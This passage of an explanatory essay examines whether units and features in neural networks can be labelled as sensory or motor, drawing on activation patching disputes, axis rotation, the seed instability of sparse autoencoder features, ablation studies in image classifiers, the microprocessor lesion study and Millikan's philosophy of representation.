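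Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real representations will usually have some component that later weights ignore, so losing some effect when that component is removed does not prove that a representation is illusory. They calculate that even $h_3$ in the small network keeps only 20 per cent of its effect in this test. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov, Lange and Nanda prefer to measure logits, because several components often share a signal and none may be able to change the answer alone.

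The calculation for $h_3$ is less damaging than it looks. By the same method, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect. If the remaining part of each direction is rescaled to length one, as in the GPT-2 experiments, both directions keep their full effect. The test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output, but this is weak evidence about GPT-2, where the two trained directions gave clearly different results.

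*Whose Effect Is It?* explains more generally why a part can have a larger effect than the whole. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In GPT-2, the part's effect was 46.7 points and the whole MLP's was roughly −8, so the rest of the MLP must have had an effect of about −55. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect will tend to find a part whose effect is offset by the rest.

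The paper tested the explanation on fourteen models by changing only the training objective. When training aimed to match the effect of swapping the whole input, rather than to maximize the probability of the desired answer, most of the excess disappeared. These results are for the last vector before the output matrix, where the correct total is known exactly. They show that a larger effect isn't better evidence that a trained direction has a role, though the direction may still have one.

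### Sensory and motor axes can both become mixed

In the three-unit network, even the difference between the signal-carrying direction and the misleading one depends on the choice of axes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that rotating the hidden layer can put the misleading direction in the place of $h_3$. They argue that real models are different because the rotation would have to combine separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

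Within one layer, however, rotation can easily change the labels. Suppose a robot's layer has a sensory axis $s$, whose activity is the light level $L$, and a motor axis $m$, whose activity is an internal turning signal $P$. The robot turns with strength $T = P$ and ignores the light. Now describe the same layer with two new axes:

$$u = \frac{s+m}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Units $u$ and $v$ have activities $a_u = (L+P)/\sqrt{2}$ and $a_v = (L-P)/\sqrt{2}$. The readout also has to rotate to keep the output the same, which gives $T = (a_u - a_v)/\sqrt{2}$.

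| $L$ | $P$ | $a_u$ | $a_v$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

Both new units respond to light, and changing either one changes the turn, so both are mixed. Yet the robot behaves exactly as before. If the layer is purely linear, its behaviour doesn't make either description more correct than the other.

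The original roles are still present after the rotation. For example, we can recover the light level from $(a_u + a_v)/\sqrt{2}$. The rotation can make a statement about "the first unit" false, but not one about the direction $s$. Researchers therefore need a reason to prefer some axes to others before they label units.

A ReLU layer gives a reason to prefer the neuron axes, because it treats each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rewrite the vector using axes along (1, 1) and (1, −1), it becomes (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and converting back gives (1, −1). Rotating the axes therefore changes the function the network computes. Reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive amounts does not, as long as the next layer's weights change to match.

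The residual stream has no nonlinear function of this kind. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix and adds its result through another. Rotating the stream doesn't change the model's output if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to match. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because rotation preserves a vector's length and the matrices can absorb the other steps of normalisation.

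Training may still leave a few unusual axes in the residual stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) cites earlier work which found that some coordinates acquire different statistics from the rest but did not connect those coordinates to any function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) found privileged axes in the MLP and attention branches of transformers but not in the residual stream. An axis with unusual statistics is real, but its statistics don't show what role it has.

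Two networks can also develop different axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) proposes giving networks the same frozen early layers, which seemed to make their later axes more alike in experiments on image classifiers. That would make labels easier to compare between networks, but only because the researchers had chosen a common starting point.

### Learned features depend on the random seed

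Since the residual stream has no obvious axes, researchers often use SAE features there. These features depend partly on the SAE's random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

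They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared, and only 30 per cent for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

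Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of just 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE might never have thought to look for the first feature.

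The instability also depends on the method. SAEs that penalise total activity were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of active features, and training for longer helped. Larger dictionaries were less consistent.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the test was more lenient, since it compared only decoder vectors and let several features match the same feature in another SAE. The average combines many features that recurred in nearly every SAE with a smaller group that recurred in almost none.

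Stable features contribute more to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from the SAE's reconstruction and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Removing the stable features harmed next-token prediction much more. The unstable features were mostly active on spelling patterns, punctuation and word fragments.

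Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the space they spanned was similar from one SAE to another. The SAEs seem to find the same region of activity and divide it along different axes, much as $s, m$ and $u, v$ divide the same plane. A sensory or motor label for a stable feature is therefore fairly safe from this objection, but a label for an unstable one may reflect the seed more than the model. Even stability doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, because every SAE could share the same bias.

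### Selectivity and importance

The premise that a role holds across inputs and tasks is easiest to test in networks that sort images into classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. The formula has the same form as the visuomovement index, but it compares two sets of images instead of two moments in a trial.

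They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did. If selective units are the most important, removing them should cause the most damage. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

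Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one of 365 classes changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

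For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class. With 365 classes, the largest drop will be partly due to chance, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with random directions in place of units. Removing a unit generally hurt its worst class more than removing a random direction did. This supports the idea that the built-in axes of such a layer are special.

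The more selective a unit was, the more its removal tended to reduce accuracy on the class most affected. Yet Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less for overall accuracy, presumably because less selective units contribute to more classes. What activates a unit can therefore help predict which outputs it affects, but not how important it is to the network as a whole.

Redundant units complicate single-unit ablations here too. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for only a few and some for none, and that several units could represent the same feature. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), removing units one at a time in an earlier study gave little sign that selectivity helped, but removing several together suggested that it did.

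Another difficulty is that the network learned with the unit in place. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that removing a unit afterwards can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos approached this question by discouraging selectivity during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) uses a similar approach and reports that suppressing selectivity early in training impairs learning. Selective units may therefore be important while a network is learning, even if it can later do without them.

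### Lesions of a microprocessor

A lesion that harms only one task can still suggest the wrong role. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

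Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. Each transistor performs a tiny step, such as part of an addition, that any program might use. A transistor that was necessary only for Donkey Kong might also be necessary for a fourth game, so it would be misleading to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Recording from the transistors could be just as misleading. The activity of some tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although their function is not to represent brightness. A transistor could therefore appear to have a sensory role in one experiment and a role in a particular game in another, when neither is its actual function.

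The comparison with a trained network is imperfect because engineers designed the chip to run any program, while training can adapt a unit to one kind of input. The images that activated the bed unit in AlexNet were clearly related to the classes that the network recognized less accurately without it, and the two results together are better evidence than either alone. But the label still covers only the classes tested. A second task can change the description entirely, as with the evolved agent that used the same two interneurons to catch circles and balance a pole.

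### Signals that describe and direct

Even if a unit's causes and effects were stable, "sensory" and "motor" might not be separate kinds. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that some representations both describe a situation and direct an action. She named them after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end.

One of Millikan's examples is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call serves its purpose only if there is food where the hen is and the chicks come to eat it, so it means something like both "there's food here" and "come here and eat". Millikan thinks the call leads the chick straight from the situation to the action, without the chick having to work out what to do from two separate messages. She considers such signals more basic than purely descriptive ones, which an animal can use only by combining them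 with a goal.

The stretch-sensitive neuron in the knee-jerk reflex seems to have both a sensory and a motor role, since its firing indicates a stretch and makes the muscle contract. Its signal need not be only one or the other, just as a hen's call can both indicate food and summon her chicks.

One objection draws on David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which distinguishes signals that inform from signals that command by who has a choice. A signal is more like a statement if the receiver can decide how to respond, and more like an order if the sender decides what should happen and the receiver complies. When neither has a choice, as may be the case with the hen and her chicks, a critic could say that the call is neither a statement nor an order, so calling it both explains nothing.

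A second objection is that the idea might cover far too much, since every hidden unit has causes and effects. Millikan can answer that the signal must also have the function of matching the situation and producing the action, a function that natural selection supplies for the hen's call. Training might do something similar for a unit in an artificial network, but recording the unit afterwards isn't enough to show that it was useful in a particular way during training.

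The two roles remain different even when one signal has both. If the hen calls when there is no food and the chicks come, the call has misdescribed the situation but succeeded in directing them. If there is food and the chicks ignore her, the call is accurate but fails to direct them. Millikan's argument therefore undermines the assumption that each signal must only describe or only direct, but it leaves the distinction between the two roles in place.

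Lewis's question about choice also suggests a practical test, which is whether the same signal can lead to different movements under different rules. The same signal from a visual cell can lead to opposite movements in ordinary and antisaccade trials, which makes it more like a description. If a signal produced the same movement under every rule, it would be harder to separate what it described from what it directed.

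### Small groups of neurons that language depends on

The best defence of unit labels is that a small, well-chosen group of neurons can matter far more than others. EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025) describes a study that applied a method from brain imaging to 18 language models. The researchers looked for units that were more active on real sentences than on random lists of words. Removing these units left the models unable to write coherent text, while removing random sets did not.

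Badr AlKhamissi, who led the study, says that probably fewer than 100 neurons, or about 1 per cent of units, are extremely relevant to language. The two figures can't both apply to large models, which have far more than 10,000 units. Removing random sets of units did not do the same damage, so the effect depends on which units are removed. But AlKhamissi's colleague Martin Schrimpf says they did not test whether the damaged models could still do everything else, so the units might be essential to the whole model rather than just to language.

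*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used a control that deals with this problem. The study looked at neurons whose values just before the nonlinear function have an unusually uneven distribution. Such neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs. For example, one in Pythia-1.4B separates "for" from "the", although both values are usually negative. Modern nonlinear functions preserve some of that difference, whereas ReLU would turn both values into zero.

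Kong and colleagues set only the negative values to zero in the 1 per cent of neurons with the most uneven distributions in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons. They also changed enough of the least uneven neurons to worsen the model's general predictions as much as changing the most uneven ones did, which required changing 20 to 50 per cent of the neurons in each layer.

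The models were then given pairs of sentences and had to choose the grammatical one in each pair. Changing the selected 1 per cent of neurons reduced accuracy substantially, but neither control had much effect. In Llama, the extra prediction errors were mostly on punctuation and words such as determiners and auxiliary verbs, rather than on nouns or main verbs. Because the second control did the same general damage, these results are strong evidence that the selected neurons have a specific role in grammar.

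The result from Kong and colleagues is weaker evidence for labels on single neurons, because they changed one per cent of a layer in Llama together, which is over a hundred neurons. They suggest that these neurons carry general grammatical information, because damaging them affected many constructions. The result also doesn't make the group only sensory or only motor, since the group distinguishes words in the input and affects which words the model predicts next.

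### Alternatives to fixed labels

A graded score avoids forcing a unit like this into one class, but it still depends on the axes. Suppose $L$ and $P$ in the robot's layer are independent and vary equally, and consider an axis at an angle $\theta$ from $s$ towards $m$. The light explains $\cos^2\theta$ of the variation in activity along this axis, and pushing the activity a distance of 1 along it changes the turn by $\sin\theta$. At 30 degrees, these values are 0.75 and 0.5. The scores describe the axis accurately, but they aren't a reason to choose it.

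Scores should also be reported with the conditions under which they were measured. The bed unit has almost no effect on AlexNet's overall accuracy but is important for recognizing bedrooms, so a useful label would name the classes, the measure and the kind of ablation. Such a label is harder to refute with a new task because it covers only the conditions tested, but it is also less informative. Giving a unit a separate label for every task lists results without explaining the unit, unless the labels allow someone to predict the next result.

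One can also assign the role to a population of units. In the robot's layer, the plane that contains $s$ and $m$ carries the light level and the turning signal whichever axes one uses. This approach fits the rats whose parietal neurons formed no distinct classes but together carried both the choice and the type of stimulus. It also suits unstable SAE features, whose shared space is easier to reproduce than the features themselves.

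But assigning roles to populations brings back some of the same problems. A large enough population has every role. For example, a whole layer is always both sensory and motor in some respect. If researchers train a small subspace to have the largest possible effect, they may again find one whose effect exceeds that of the whole layer. Comparing its effect with that of patching the whole layer, on inputs not used to train the subspace, would help to catch this.

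How much stability a label needs also depends on its use. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, such as what makes people click on a headline. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about surprise attract readers, they can test that idea on new headlines without the SAE, so the feature can be useful even if another SAE would have divided the text differently. But if they want to remove a feature to make a model safer, they need to know that it will have the same effect on text they haven't tested.
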